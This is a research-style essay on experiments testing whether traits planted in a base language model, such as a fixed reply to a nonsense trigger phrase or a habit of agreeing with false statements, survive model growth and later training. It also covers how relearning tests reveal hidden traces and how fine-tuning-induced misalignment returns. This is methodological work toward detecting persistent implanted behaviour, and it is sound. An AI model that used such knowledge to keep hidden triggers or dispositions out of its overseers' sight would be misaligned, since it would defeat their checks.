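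Liew and Kato instead gave larger models more tokens, to keep the ratio of tokens to parameters roughly constant.

The learning rate can also change with the growth factor. Liew and Kato tuned it separately for each size of base model, and the resulting peak was 0.004 for 100 million parameters and 0.0004 for 500 million. If researchers tuned grown models this way, those with the largest growth factors would probably get the smallest updates, which could help preserve a trait. When Liew and Kato stacked a model, they kept the learning rate of its base. An experiment on traits should keep the base's learning rate for every growth factor, including g = 1.

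### Fixed base or fixed final size

Even with D held constant, researchers can't change the growth factor g = N/n without changing the size of either the base model or the grown one.

*Stacking Your Transformers* varies the growth factor while keeping the final model size fixed. For a 24-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters, Du and colleagues used growth factors of 2, 4, 8 and 24, so the base models had 12, 6, 3 and 1 layers. For a 32-layer model with 3 billion parameters, they used factors of 4, 8, 16 and 32, with bases of 8, 4, 2 and 1 layers. They trained every base on 10 billion tokens and compared the grown models at equal total compute. In their curves, the best growth factor was between 2 and 4. The larger model still clearly beat training from scratch when grown from a 2-layer base, but models grown from 1-layer bases did worse than those trained from scratch. They had too few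 runs to fit a reliable formula for the best factor, so they recommend 4 in general.

This design almost removes the link between g and D. At g = 2, training a base on 10 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the full-size model on 5 billion. At g = 24, it takes as much as training the full-size model on about 0.4 billion. If total compute were enough to train the full-size model on 100 billion tokens, the grown models would train on between 95 and 99.6 billion.

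However, the base gets smaller as the growth factor rises, and a small base may never learn the trait. An induction head normally needs two layers, one to record each token's preceding token and another to use that record, so a 1-layer base can't pass one on. A small base may learn simpler traits only weakly. Suppose the 12-, 6-, 3- and 1-layer bases give a planted reply to 96, 88, 60 and 12 of 100 prompts, and each grown model gives it half as often as its base did. The grown models then score 48, 44, 30 and 6. Larger growth factors seem to destroy the reply, although every grown model has kept half of its base's rate. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing each base before growing it.

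In a fixed-base series, all the grown models start from the same weights, so the trait is equally strong in every base. The final size varies instead. The table compares the two series at growth factors of 2, 4 and 8.

| | Fixed base | Fixed final size |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 250 million parameters | 500, 250 and 125 million |
| Grown model | 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion | 1 billion |
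| What changes with g | Size after growth | Size before growth, and what the base has learned |
| Question it answers | How far should developers grow a base they already have? | How small a base should they train for a model of a given size? |

Let a, b and c be the changes in the trait's log-odds from doubling the base size n, the growth factor g and the final size N, and assume that these effects add up. In a fixed-base series, doubling g also doubles N, so the measured effect is b + c. In a fixed-final-size series, doubling g halves n, so the measured effect is b − a. The difference is a + c, which is what researchers would measure by doubling both n and N while keeping g constant. They can use a third series of that kind to check the other two, but not to separate a, b and c, because n and N determine g. Statisticians have the same problem separating the effects of age, birth year and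 current year.

This matters little to developers, since they can't change the growth factor alone either. If they already have a base model, they need to know b + c. If they have fixed the final size and are choosing a base, they need to know b − a.

Liew and Kato's scaling law across model sizes has the same limitation. They used a growth factor of 2 in those experiments, so the grown model was always twice as large as its base, and the law fits equally well with either size. They also stacked a 100-million-parameter base by a factor of 4, but fitted those runs separately and left the growth factor as a variable for future work.

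### A crossed design

Researchers can vary the growth factor (g) and the number of added tokens (D) separately by testing every combination of the two. In the running example, they could use growth factors of 1, 2 and 4, and test the trait after 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion added tokens. They would do this for both an implanted lineage (the implanted base and every model that comes from it) and a clean lineage. This gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 combinations.

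| Added tokens | g = 1 (250 million) | g = 2 (500 million) | g = 4 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The base model itself | Immediate effect of doubling | Immediate effect of quadrupling |
| 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion | Erosion without growth | Erosion after doubling | Erosion after quadrupling |

The g = 1 column repeats the ungrown pair, matched as before, at several points in training. It shows how quickly the trait fades without growth.

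For the zero-token row, researchers apply the growth operator and test the model before making any updates. This divides the total change in a trait into two parts:

final score − base score = (score at zero tokens − base score) + (final score − score at zero tokens).

The loss of a planted reply has two parts, the drop at the moment of growth and the erosion during later training. For example, an implanted base model might give the planted reply to 80 of 100 prompts. Stacking reduces this to 60, and training on 20 billion added tokens reduces it to 20. The ungrown model falls from 80 to 40 over the same tokens. In log-odds, stacking causes a drop of 0.98, and later training causes a drop of 1.79 in both models. Growth therefore weakened the reply immediately but didn't make it fade faster afterward. The final scores of 20 and 40 alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish this from faster erosion.

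A low score at zero tokens may reflect a temporary disruption from stacking rather than permanent loss of the trait. Testing again after 0.1 billion and 1 billion tokens, and measuring held-out loss at the same points, would show whether the trait recovers along with the model's general performance. The clean models need the same tests, in case the disruption produces something that looks like the trait.

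### A published grid without an ungrown column

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a grid of this kind for ordinary abilities in *Nexusformer*. Nexusformer is a transformer variant that prepares each input to attention with three matrices in sequence instead of one, and it grows by enlarging those matrices. They trained a base with 240 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and grew it to three sizes. The scores are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks.

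| Added tokens | 300 million | 380 million | 440 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 10 billion | 43.0 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| 20 billion | 43.7 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| 30 billion | 43.8 | 46.3 | 45.9 |
| 40 billion | 43.3 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| 50 billion | 44.1 | 46.2 | 44.0 |
| 60 billion | 45.2 | 44.5 | 44.5 |

The top row is constant because the growth operator preserves the base model's function. In the lower rows, the best size depends on the number of added tokens. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 380 million parameters is the best size to grow to because that model scores highest at 30 billion added tokens, but the smallest model scores highest at 60 billion. Some scores jump by about 2 points between neighbouring rows, so many of these differences could be noise.

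The grid has no g = 1 column, so it can't show how much the base would have improved on the added tokens without growing. That column would be especially useful here because Nexusformer's published equations start every new weight at zero. Taken literally, this would keep the new weights at zero permanently, since each one's gradient has another new weight or a new activation as a factor, and those are zero too. The zeroing operator in *Stacking Your Transformers* avoids this when it widens a layer by zeroing only the new neurons' outgoing weights and giving the other new weights random values. Nexusformer's code may differ from its equations. If it doesn't, the three columns are effectively three runs of the same 240-million-parameter model, and an ungrown column would look much like them.

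### One long run for each growth factor

The 30 combinations need only six runs after growth, one for each growth factor in each lineage. The zero-token tests need no training. The other tests can use Liew and Kato's schedule of one long run with short final branches. Each main run lasts for 36 billion added tokens, and branches from its checkpoints at 4.5, 9, 18 and 36 billion end at 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion, respectively.

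Each run then takes 36 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 43.5 billion tokens, compared with 75 billion for four separate runs. With both base models, the whole design requires about 9.4 × 10²⁰ operations, seven times as many as the single grown model in the running example.

Measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest why the branches are worth running. The team recorded the loss every 3 billion tokens as a model grown to 380 million parameters continued training. The loss started at 2.51, rose to 2.62 after 3 billion tokens and was still 2.54 after 24 billion. It then fell to 2.36 over the next 3 billion. A learning rate that rises when training resumes and falls near the end would produce this pattern. The early rise in loss also means that a test after the first few billion tokens can't replace one at zero added tokens, even when the operator preserves the function exactly.

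Checkpoints from one run are not statistically independent, because they share their starting weights and the order of their data. If a run happens to retain the trait unusually well, all its later scores will probably be high. Repeating the design with new base pairs is therefore more informative than adding checkpoints.

### A regression for the whole grid

A regression can combine the results from all the models. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) describes a comparable analysis, across 109 training configurations, of how well models use distant parts of a long text. Its three separate predictors are the number of parameters, the number of tokens in ordinary pretraining, and the number of tokens in later training on long texts.

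For a trait in a grown model, let I be 1 in the implanted lineage and 0 in the clean one. Let G = log₂ g, which is 0, 1 or 2 in the crossed design, and let T = log₂(D / 5 billion), which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The model is

log-odds = β₀ + β₁I + β₂G + β₃T + β₄IG + β₅IT + β₆GT + β₇IGT.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of the trait in the clean, ungrown model after 5 billion added tokens |
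| β₁ | Inherited part in the ungrown model at that point |
| β₂ | Change in the clean model at that point for each doubling of g |
| β₃ | What the clean, ungrown model learns from each doubling of D |
| β₄ | Change in the inherited part at 5 billion tokens for each doubling of g |
| β₅ | Change in the inherited part of the ungrown model for each doubling of D (negative if it fades) |
| β₆ | How much each doubling of g adds to what a clean model learns from a doubling of D |
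| β₇ | How much each doubling of g changes the fading of the inherited part (positive if growth slows it) |

Subtracting the clean prediction from the implanted one leaves β₁ + β₄G + β₅T + β₇GT, which is the inherited part at any growth factor and number of added tokens.

In the tied designs, the regression can't separate an effect of growth from an effect of added tokens, because T always equals 4 − G with the fixed budget and always equals G with 20 tokens per parameter.

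This regression has to exclude the zero-token row because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Liew and Kato avoid this problem in their power laws by adding 1 to the token count. That works for their purpose, but here it would put 32 doublings between the first two rows and only three between 5 and 40 billion tokens, so the zero-token row would almost completely determine the slope. It is better to report the immediate loss separately and fit the regression to the rows with added tokens.

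### Telling persistence from faster convergence

Growth might help an inherited trait persist, or it might not affect inheritance but help the model learn the trait sooner from the added text. The next table gives the predictions of both explanations for a hypothetical trait that ordinary text teaches slowly, such as agreeing with false statements. The numbers are percentages of test prompts on which the model shows the trait.

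| Models | g | 5 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted, under either explanation | 1 | 73 | 60 | 45 | 31 |
| | 2 | 73 | 67 | 60 | 52 |
| | 4 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Clean, if growth helps the trait persist | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Clean, if growth speeds up learning | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| | 2 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 29 |
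| | 4 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 |

The implanted models have the same scores under both explanations. At g = 4 the trait stays at 73 per cent throughout, which looks like perfect persistence. If growth helps the trait persist, the clean models learn it equally slowly at every growth factor. If growth speeds up learning instead, the inherited part fades as fast at g = 4 as at g = 1, and the model relearns enough from the added text to make up the loss.

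In the regression, both cases have β₀ = −3, β₁ = 4, β₃ = 0.4 and β₅ = −1, while β₂ and β₄ are zero. Persistence gives β₆ = 0 and β₇ = 0.3, and faster learning gives β₆ = 0.3 and β₇ = 0. The implanted models alone determine only the sum of β₆ and β₇, which is 0.3 in both cases.

Measuring the gap between the implanted and clean models in percentage points would make faster learning look as if growth had slightly protected the inheritance. If growth speeds up learning, the gap after 40 billion tokens is 17 points at g = 1 and 23 points at g = 4, but in log-odds it is 1.0 in both cases.

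With 1,000 prompts per test, sampling error gives β₇ a standard error of about 0.045 in this example, so an estimate of 0.3 would be easy to distinguish from zero. Variation between runs is a more serious problem. Six runs give only six slopes over time, and the regression fits four coefficients (β₃, β₅, β₆ and β₇) to them, which leaves very little information about how much slopes differ by chance. Three base pairs would give 18 slopes for the same four coefficients but take three times as much compute.

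The straight lines are also an approximation. Going from g = 1 to g = 2 introduces a growth operator, whereas going from 2 to 4 only increases its effect, so the first step may matter more than the second. If the scores at g = 2 fall well off the line between those at g = 1 and g = 4, researchers should add a separate term for whether the model was grown. Faster learning can't widen the gap between clean models indefinitely. Once the grown models have learned all they can about the trait from the text, the ungrown ones may catch up, and β₆ will shrink or change sign if the researchers extend the grid to much larger values of D.

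If β₆ is positive, the clean grown models could be learning faster because they were grown or because they are larger. Both are true of them in a fixed-base series, and larger models can learn some rare traits that smaller ones miss. Added-data models with 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters would help to separate these causes. If learning speeds up with size as much in these models as in the clean grown models, size alone is enough to explain β₆.

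## Can a trait that has disappeared still be detected by how fast it is relearned?

Further training can make a trait disappear from both lineages in the crossed design. Suppose that after 20 billion added tokens, neither the grown implanted model nor the grown clean model gives the planted reply to any of 100 prompts containing the nonsense phrase. The inherited part of the score, T − T₀, is then zero. But if researchers teach both models the reply, the implanted one may learn it from fewer examples, because its weights still carry traces of the earlier training. This reduction in the training needed to relearn a trait, relative to a matched model that never learned it, is called the relearning savings.

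### Savings in people and in networks

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced savings in 1885 as a measure of memory. Someone who memorised a poem six months ago may be unable to recite a line of it, yet still relearn it faster than a similar new poem. Ebbinghaus worked mostly with lists of nonsense syllables and calculated

savings = (L − Lₜ) / L,

where L is the time needed to learn a list to a fixed standard and Lₜ is the time needed to relearn it to the same standard after a delay t. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, reanalyse one of his experiments. A set of six new lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn. When he had repeated the lists 32 times the day before, he needed 863 seconds, or 32 per cent less.

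Murre and Chessa also show when savings equal the share of a memory that remains. Suppose memory strength grows at a constant rate v, so that learning a list takes it to strength vL. After the delay, a share f of that strength is left, and relearning has to supply the rest:

vL = f · vL + vLₜ, so (L − Lₜ) / L = f.

This result holds for any standard of learning, but only if strength grows steadily with study time. Neural networks often learn in bursts, so savings of 20 per cent do not mean that 20 per cent of a trait is left.

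Ebbinghaus's formula compares a learner with its own earlier performance, but people get better at memorising lists with practice, so the second attempt may be faster even if they remember nothing from the first. Neural networks show a similar effect. When Plantinga and colleagues switched speech recognition models from German to French, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy after 3,000 updates, 30 per cent fewer than models learning French from random weights, although neither group had trained on French before. A relearning test for neural networks therefore needs a comparison model with as much training in everything except the trait.

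### A test on 192 invented facts

Zhou (2026) made such a comparison in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and invented facts, for example that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Each kind of fact had eight possible answers, and Zhou discarded any fact for which the model already ranked the chosen answer first. Zhou used 384 of the remaining 576 facts to choose the settings and the other 192 for the final test.

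Zhou gave the model three different training histories:

| History | Training statements about the example fact |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code; zoridium is the element of something else |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

Zhou gave each fact every history, each in a different copy of the model, so that the histories could be compared on the same fact. All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which included none of the tested ones. After 100 steps of this stream, Zhou retrained a fresh copy of each model on two statements of a single fact. Zhou reset the optimizer each time and used both statements in every update, so that neither old running averages nor the order of the data could give one history an advantage.

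For each fact, the gain in the log-odds of the correct answer after u updates is

g(u) = log-odds after u updates − log-odds before retraining.

Zhou averaged the gain over u = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to get ḡ, then calculated

S = average over all facts of (ḡ in the learned history − ḡ in the control history).

S was 0.177 nats (natural-log units), which means that retraining raised the odds of the correct answer by about an extra 19 per cent if the model had once learned the fact. The three random seeds gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and the confidence interval excluded zero each time.

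The wrong-answer history tests whether the models relearned faster only because they had practised answering questions about Myrorak's element. If so, models that had learned the wrong element should also have relearned faster than the controls. Their average advantage was −0.002 nats, compared with 0.170 for the learned history in the same set of runs. Practice is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out, because the wrong answer competes with the right one during retraining and could have cancelled out a small benefit.

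To express the savings in updates, Zhou also taught the model 192 facts that it had never seen in any form. It typically needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates to give the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent. The learned history reached this level about 0.69 updates sooner than the control history, which is roughly 18 per cent of the updates needed to teach a new fact. This figure is less certain than the 0.177 nats, because the never-seen facts differ from those used to compare the two histories and the interval for one of the three seeds included zero.

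### Forgetting was incomplete

The facts the model had learned in Zhou's experiment had not disappeared when retraining began. Their log-odds were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher than those of the control facts, more than twice the measured savings. This higher starting level might have sped up learning, in which case measuring the savings would add nothing to what could already be learned from the model's answers. But when Zhou compared facts with equal starting levels, the advantage grew to between 0.222 and 0.264 nats.

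Zhou also tried to force deeper forgetting by training the models on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. The gap shrank to about 0.09 nats, but only because this training broke the models. Models with either history fell to chance, and perplexity on the training stream rose to about 1,900.

A high starting level can hide savings too. S was −4.89 before the stream of new facts began, because the model already knew the learned facts and had almost no room to improve. A measure based on gains is therefore useful only after a trait has faded.

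Zhou had planned to test relearning at a point where models with the two histories behaved equivalently, with a limit of 0.03 on the Jensen–Shannon distance between them. This distance is zero when two models give the same probabilities to all the answers. The limit was tighter than ordinary seed variation, since models with the same history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart. Models with different histories came within about 0.042 of each other, nearly as close as could be expected.

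### A control for related experience

Zhou's stream of new facts was short. Plantinga and colleagues trained speech models that went much longer without their first language. The models trained on German for 8,400 updates, then on French until they converged, and then on German again. They reached 70 per cent accuracy on German with 14.3 per cent fewer updates than models that had trained only on French before German.

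The early-German models also needed 12.8 per cent fewer updates than the control models that had started with English, so early English reduced the number of updates by less than 2 per cent. Almost all of the reduction was therefore specific to German. The similarity of the models' internal representations had not clearly separated the two groups, so relearning speed is the more informative test here.

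To find where the savings came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between early-German and French-only models. Layers from different models don't work together immediately, so the researchers trained the first and last fully connected parts of the transplanted layers on French for 2,000 updates and kept everything else fixed. They then measured how fast each hybrid learned German. Swapping the lowest four of the twelve layers left the smallest difference between the two kinds of model.

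Plantinga and colleagues also did not lower the learning rate late in training. Small updates at the end of a run might preserve old traces by barely changing the weights, and not lowering the rate rules this out. Developers of language models normally lower it, so their models might keep more traces than the models in this study did.

### Matching a model that never had the capability

In the speech experiment, the early-German and French-only models were about equally good at French, but the experimenters had not trained them to respond identically to German. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) matched their models more closely in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model, which they call the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce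 the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, a procedure known as distillation, until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

When Lee and colleagues retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division and then imitated an oracle that had not learned them. The formerly capable model was faster at every learning rate they tried.

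They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the oracle. It ended with nearly the same behaviour as the formerly bilingual model, but learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The formerly bilingual model's faster relearning must therefore come from something left in its weights that the models' outputs did not reveal. A similar control would help in a growth experiment. If a model with random starting weights imitates the grown implanted model but doesn't learn the trait as fast, the grown model's remaining behaviour cannot explain its faster relearning.

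Lee and colleagues then damaged the weights to see how much of the trace they could remove. They started from a model that they had trained to suppress a capability and calculated

damaged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × β × random noise.

Training the damaged model to imitate the original repaired it. The larger α was, the more training the model needed to relearn the capability. An α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

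Some growth operators damage weights in a similar way. Mallik and colleagues' operator shrinks the base model's weights to 40 per cent of their size and adds noise, which resembles an α of 0.6. Such an operator might remove much of what allows a trait to return quickly, whereas stacking copies the weights unchanged. No one seems to have tested this. The comparison is imperfect because Lee and colleagues repaired their models by training them to imitate a model without the capability, while a grown model trains on ordinary text.

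Models can show savings, or faster relearning, for dispositions as well as for facts and skills. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Further fine-tuning on harmless data removed the bad behaviour, but a few steps on the harmful data brought it back. The bad behaviour returned faster in models whose first harmful fine-tuning had lasted longer. This case is closer to a planted habit than language loss is, although the models did not grow between the two rounds of harmful fine-tuning.

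### Relearning tests for grown models

Growing a model can itself make it learn faster, as in *From Growing to Looping*. If researchers compare a grown model that was implanted with the trait to an ungrown model that was not, they may mistake a general increase in learning speed for a trace of the trait.

They should therefore compare the implanted and clean lineages at the same size, and teach each model both the old trait and a new one that neither lineage has had. In the running example, the old trait is the planted reply, and the new trait could be adding a proverb whenever a prompt mentions the weather. The invented results below are the number of training dialogues each model needs to show a trait on 50 of 100 prompts.

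| | Planted reply, clean | Planted reply, implanted | Savings | New trait, clean | New trait, implanted | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrown | 800 | 480 | 40% | 800 | 760 | 5% |
| Grown | 400 | 300 | 25% | 400 | 380 | 5% |

The grown clean model learns the planted reply from half as many dialogues as the ungrown clean model, though neither had the reply before. Comparing the grown implanted model with the ungrown clean one would suggest savings of 62.5 per cent, most of which come from growth. Comparing the two grown models gives savings of 25 per cent.

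The new trait shows that the implanted models learn any rule of this kind slightly faster. Dividing the ratios removes this general effect:

trait-specific savings = 1 − (300/400) / (380/400) = 21 per cent.

The same calculation gives 37 per cent for the ungrown models. In this example, some of the trait remains hidden after growth, but less than would have remained without growth.

Another control follows Zhou's wrong-answer history. Researchers could train a base model to answer the same nonsense phrase with a different fixed sentence, then grow it the same way. If its successor also learns the planted reply faster than the grown clean model does, what is inherited may be a tendency to treat the phrase as a cue, rather than the link between the phrase and the planted reply.

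The relearning runs should use copies of the models, because teaching the trait to the originals would spoil them for later tests. All copies need the same dialogues in the same order and a fresh optimizer. A learning rate that suits a model with 250 million parameters may not suit one with 1 billion, so repeating the test at several rates is safer.

Researchers should also use more than one standard for counting the trait as learned. Suppose the implanted model skips a slow early phase and so always needs 100 fewer dialogues than the clean model. If the clean model needs 200 dialogues to show the trait on 20 prompts and 400 to show it on 50, the savings are 50 per cent by the first standard and 25 per cent by the second. The advantage in Zhou's experiment also came early, so a very high standard might miss it.

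A trait may remain even when a model scores zero on a test for it. A model that gives the planted reply to none of 100 prompts could still give it about 3 per cent of the time. Measuring the probability of the reply directly would show whether the implanted model is already more likely than the clean one to give it before relearning begins.

If the savings are real, exchanging layers could help locate their source, but stacking makes this harder because it copies each layer. When developers stack a 6-layer base model four times, layer 1 becomes layers 1, 7, 13 and 19 of the grown model. A trace in layer 1 could remain in any of the four copies, so researchers would have to exchange all four together before concluding that the layer doesn't matter.

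### Persistence and facilitated relearning

Faster relearning shows that a trace of a trait remains at one point in training, but not whether a trait present at the end persisted throughout or disappeared and came back. To separate these possibilities, researchers can train both grown lineages on two versions of the added text, one without any examples of the trait and one with them. If the trait is an implanted habit of agreeing with false statements, the first version would leave out dialogues in which someone agrees with one.

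| Explanation | Implanted model, trait-free text | Implanted model, text with the trait | Clean model, text with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Trait remains | Trait remains | Trait absent at first |
| Facilitated relearning | Trait fades | Trait fades, then returns | Trait appears later than in the implanted model |
| Relearning | Trait fades | Trait fades, then returns | Trait appears just as soon |

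The clean model should also train on the trait-free text. If it acquires the trait there, the researchers have missed some examples.

A trait can sometimes come back without any new examples of it. In Zhou's experiment, the gap between learned and control facts shrank to about 0.4 nats, then widened again to more than 1 nat, although the stream never repeated the learned facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites older work in which training small networks on unrelated associations restored ones they had forgotten. If training on trait-free text restores the habit in an implanted model but never produces it in the clean model, the habit is inherited from the base model, even though it was absent for a while.

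Frequent checkpoints are necessary to notice such a gap. Zhou's first, widely spaced tests put the lowest point at step 250, with a difference of 1.1 to 1.5 nats. More frequent tests showed the much deeper low point between steps 75 and 125. Researchers who test a grown model only at the beginning and after 20 billion added tokens might likewise conclude that a trait persisted when it had disappeared for several billion tokens in between. The tests should be closest together just after growth, when the disturbance is greatest.

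Relearning tests from several of these checkpoints can show whether the implanted model still has savings at the low point. If it does, and it later regains the trait from text containing it sooner than the clean model learns it, facilitated relearning is the best explanation. If the savings are gone, and both models then acquire the trait at the same rate, the implanted model has relearned it without help from the earlier implant.

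The timing of the relearning test matters because savings may not last. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned a set of rules arranged in levels and were then fine-tuned in a way that suppressed some of them. Early on, the networks stopped using the suppressed rules but still represented them internally, and they relearned rules at most levels much faster than a network with random weights learned them. After long fine-tuning, they kept this advantage only for rules at the highest level, and they relearned rules at the three lowest levels more slowly than the random network did.

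Slower relearning might mean that the network first had to undo the suppression, which is the study's explanation for its results at the lowest level. It could also reflect a general loss of flexibility after long training, which a random network does not control for. So a lack of savings does not show that the base model never had the trait.

The evidence on how long savings last is mixed. Zhou found savings of 0.18 to 0.21 nats between steps 50 and 250, falling slightly to 0.16 by step 400. In the speech models, savings lasted until the end of French training. But sounds are basic features that a model can reuse for another language, while ordinary text does not reinforce an arbitrary reply to a nonsense phrase. Savings for such a reply could well disappear within 20 billion tokens, so researchers should test for them before training ends.

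### Why surviving structure is not a surviving trait

Lok's experiments show why looking for traces in a grown model's structure is not enough without relearning tests. Lok's operator added 36 layers, each with an adjustable gate, to a 12-layer model. Lok measured the added capacity by counting the independent ways the gates could change the model's output, and found 36 immediately after growth. When Lok disabled a quarter of the new layers as a check, the count fell to 27, as expected.

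The count was still 36 after all the later training, even when the model had lost what it had learned before. In one series of runs, training on code after books raised the model's perplexity on the books from about 28 to between 437 and 481. In another, Lok trained the whole model on data that conflicted with its original training, and perplexity on the original text rose from 25.9 to about 127. The model had kept its added capacity but was using it differently. After training on code, most of the directions in which the gates changed the output were nearly at right angles to those after training on books.

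The one-weight model f(x) = θx shows how this is possible. Changing θ by some amount changes the output by x times that amount, whether θ is 2 or −2. The model's capacity to change is therefore the same in both cases, even though its outputs are opposite.

Lok did not measure relearning speed, and the count of directions covers only the capacity that growth added, so the original weights might still contain a trace of an old trait. But intact capacity is no evidence of such a trace. An implanted model and a clean model grown this way both gain 36 directions, so the number of directions cannot explain why one relearns a trait faster than the other.

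## What would a complete experiment include, and how much of it has been done?

Relearning tests and most of the other comparisons described so far need a matched model that never had the trait. In the running example, six models are enough for nearly all of these comparisons. A seventh, the added-data model, is worth including for traits that models learn from ordinary text.

| Model | Training | Question it helps to answer | Operations |
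|---|---|---|---|
| Grown implanted | Implanted base, growth, 20 billion added tokens | Is the trait still there after growth? | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Grown clean | Clean base, growth, the same added tokens | How much of the trait would be there anyway? | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Ungrown implanted | Implanted base, the same added tokens | How well does the trait last without growth? | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ungrown clean | Clean base, the same added tokens | How much of it does a small model learn from the added text? | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
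| Two-stage | Full size from random weights, on the implanted base's documents, then the added tokens | How well does the trait last in a model that was always large? | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Clean twin of the two-stage model | The same, but with the clean base's documents | Does a full-size model acquire the trait without the implant or growth? | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Added-data (optional) | Full size from random weights, on the added tokens only | Can the added text teach the trait by itself? | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

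Training the two base models takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The two grown runs add 2.4 × 10²⁰, the two ungrown continuations 6 × 10¹⁹, and the two from-scratch runs of 30 billion tokens 3.6 × 10²⁰. One set of six models takes 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations, and three sets with different random seeds take about 2.1 × 10²¹. By the same formula, that is a sixth of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as Du and colleagues did. Compute should not be much of an obstacle for a group that already studies growth at that scale.

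The added-data model raises the total compute for a set to 8.1 × 10²⁰. It adds little evidence about the planted reply, because the clean twin has also trained on the added text at full size without the implant. If the twin never gives the reply, a model probably can't learn it from the added text. The added-data model is worth the extra compute for the stereotype, because the twin's edited base documents may still contain traces of it.

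### Checks before growth

Researchers should confirm that the implant worked before they grow the models. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou saved the starting models only when all the copies in a group passed fixed tests at the same point in training. Models that had learned the facts had to answer at least 90 per cent correctly. In the control models, the log-odds of the correct answer had to be −0.5 or lower, a probability of at most 38 per cent. The shared stopping point matters as much as the thresholds, because if the implanted base trained for longer than the clean one, the extra training might explain later differences between them.

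The choice of growth operator can simplify the experiment. *HyperCloning*, an operator used in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), doubles a layer's width by arranging four copies of its weight matrix W at half strength. It adds noise η to one copy in each row and subtracts the same noise from the other. Because the wider layer receives the old input x twice, the noise cancels:

(W/2 + η)x + (W/2 − η)x = Wx.

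The trait is therefore undisturbed at the start, so any decline must come from later training. Results from this operator might not apply to stacking, which disturbs the trait.

Width growth also complicates the choice of training settings. In small regression networks, Mallik and colleagues found that settings tuned for the base worked less well as the growth factor rose, both for networks trained from scratch and for their own growth operator. Adjusting the settings to the network's width by a standard rule gave close to the best result. Researchers could keep the base's settings for the grown and ungrown pairs and use the rule for the two-stage model and its twin. But if the trait then lasted longer in the two-stage model than in the grown one, the difference might be due to the learning rate.

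### Which models to leave out first

The two-stage model and its clean twin take more than half the compute, and neither is needed to measure inheritance. For the planted reply, researchers should drop the twin first, since it will almost certainly never give the reply. But if the grown clean model unexpectedly gave the reply, they could not tell without the twin whether growth or size was the cause.

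If researchers also leave out the two-stage model, they lose the comparison with a model that was large when it learned the trait. A weak trait in the grown model might then just mean that the base was too small to learn it firmly. For the stereotype, the two-stage model is the less informative of the two, so researchers can leave it out first. They can save a little more compute by replacing its twin with the added-data model.

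The ungrown pair takes only 9 per cent of the compute for a full set, so dropping it saves little. Without it, researchers can't tell whether growth weakened the trait or the added tokens would have weakened it in any model. A developer who is only deciding whether to replace a base model doesn't need to know this.

The grown clean model should be the last control to be cut. An experiment on the stereotype can't measure inheritance without it. In an experiment on the planted reply, the grown clean model will probably score zero, but it is still the baseline for a relearning test.

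The two bases, the grown pair, and the ungrown pair together take 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations. Six such sets take slightly less compute than three full sets and are a better use of it for most purposes.

Using two implanted lineages as controls for each other would give results for two traits without adding a lineage. But this design has no model without an implant, so researchers could not measure the general effect of implanting a trait.

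### From results to conclusions

The next table covers scores after all 20 billion added tokens, in an experiment where the implanted base and the two-stage model both showed the trait at the end of the first stage. "Yes" means a model clearly shows the trait.

| Grown implanted | Grown clean | Ungrown implanted | Ungrown clean | Two-stage | Clean twin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
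| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | The trait is inherited, and it lasts with or without growth |
| Yes | No | No | No | No | No | The trait is inherited, and growth helped it last |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | The trait is inherited, and greater size may be why it lasted |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Growth, or a change that came with it, removed or hid the trait |
| No | No | No | No | Yes | No | The trait lasts only if the model is large when it learns it |
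| Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Growth produces the trait or helps the model learn it from text |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Full-size models learn the trait from text, with no sign of inheritance |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The text teaches the trait to every model, and the effect of growth is unknown |
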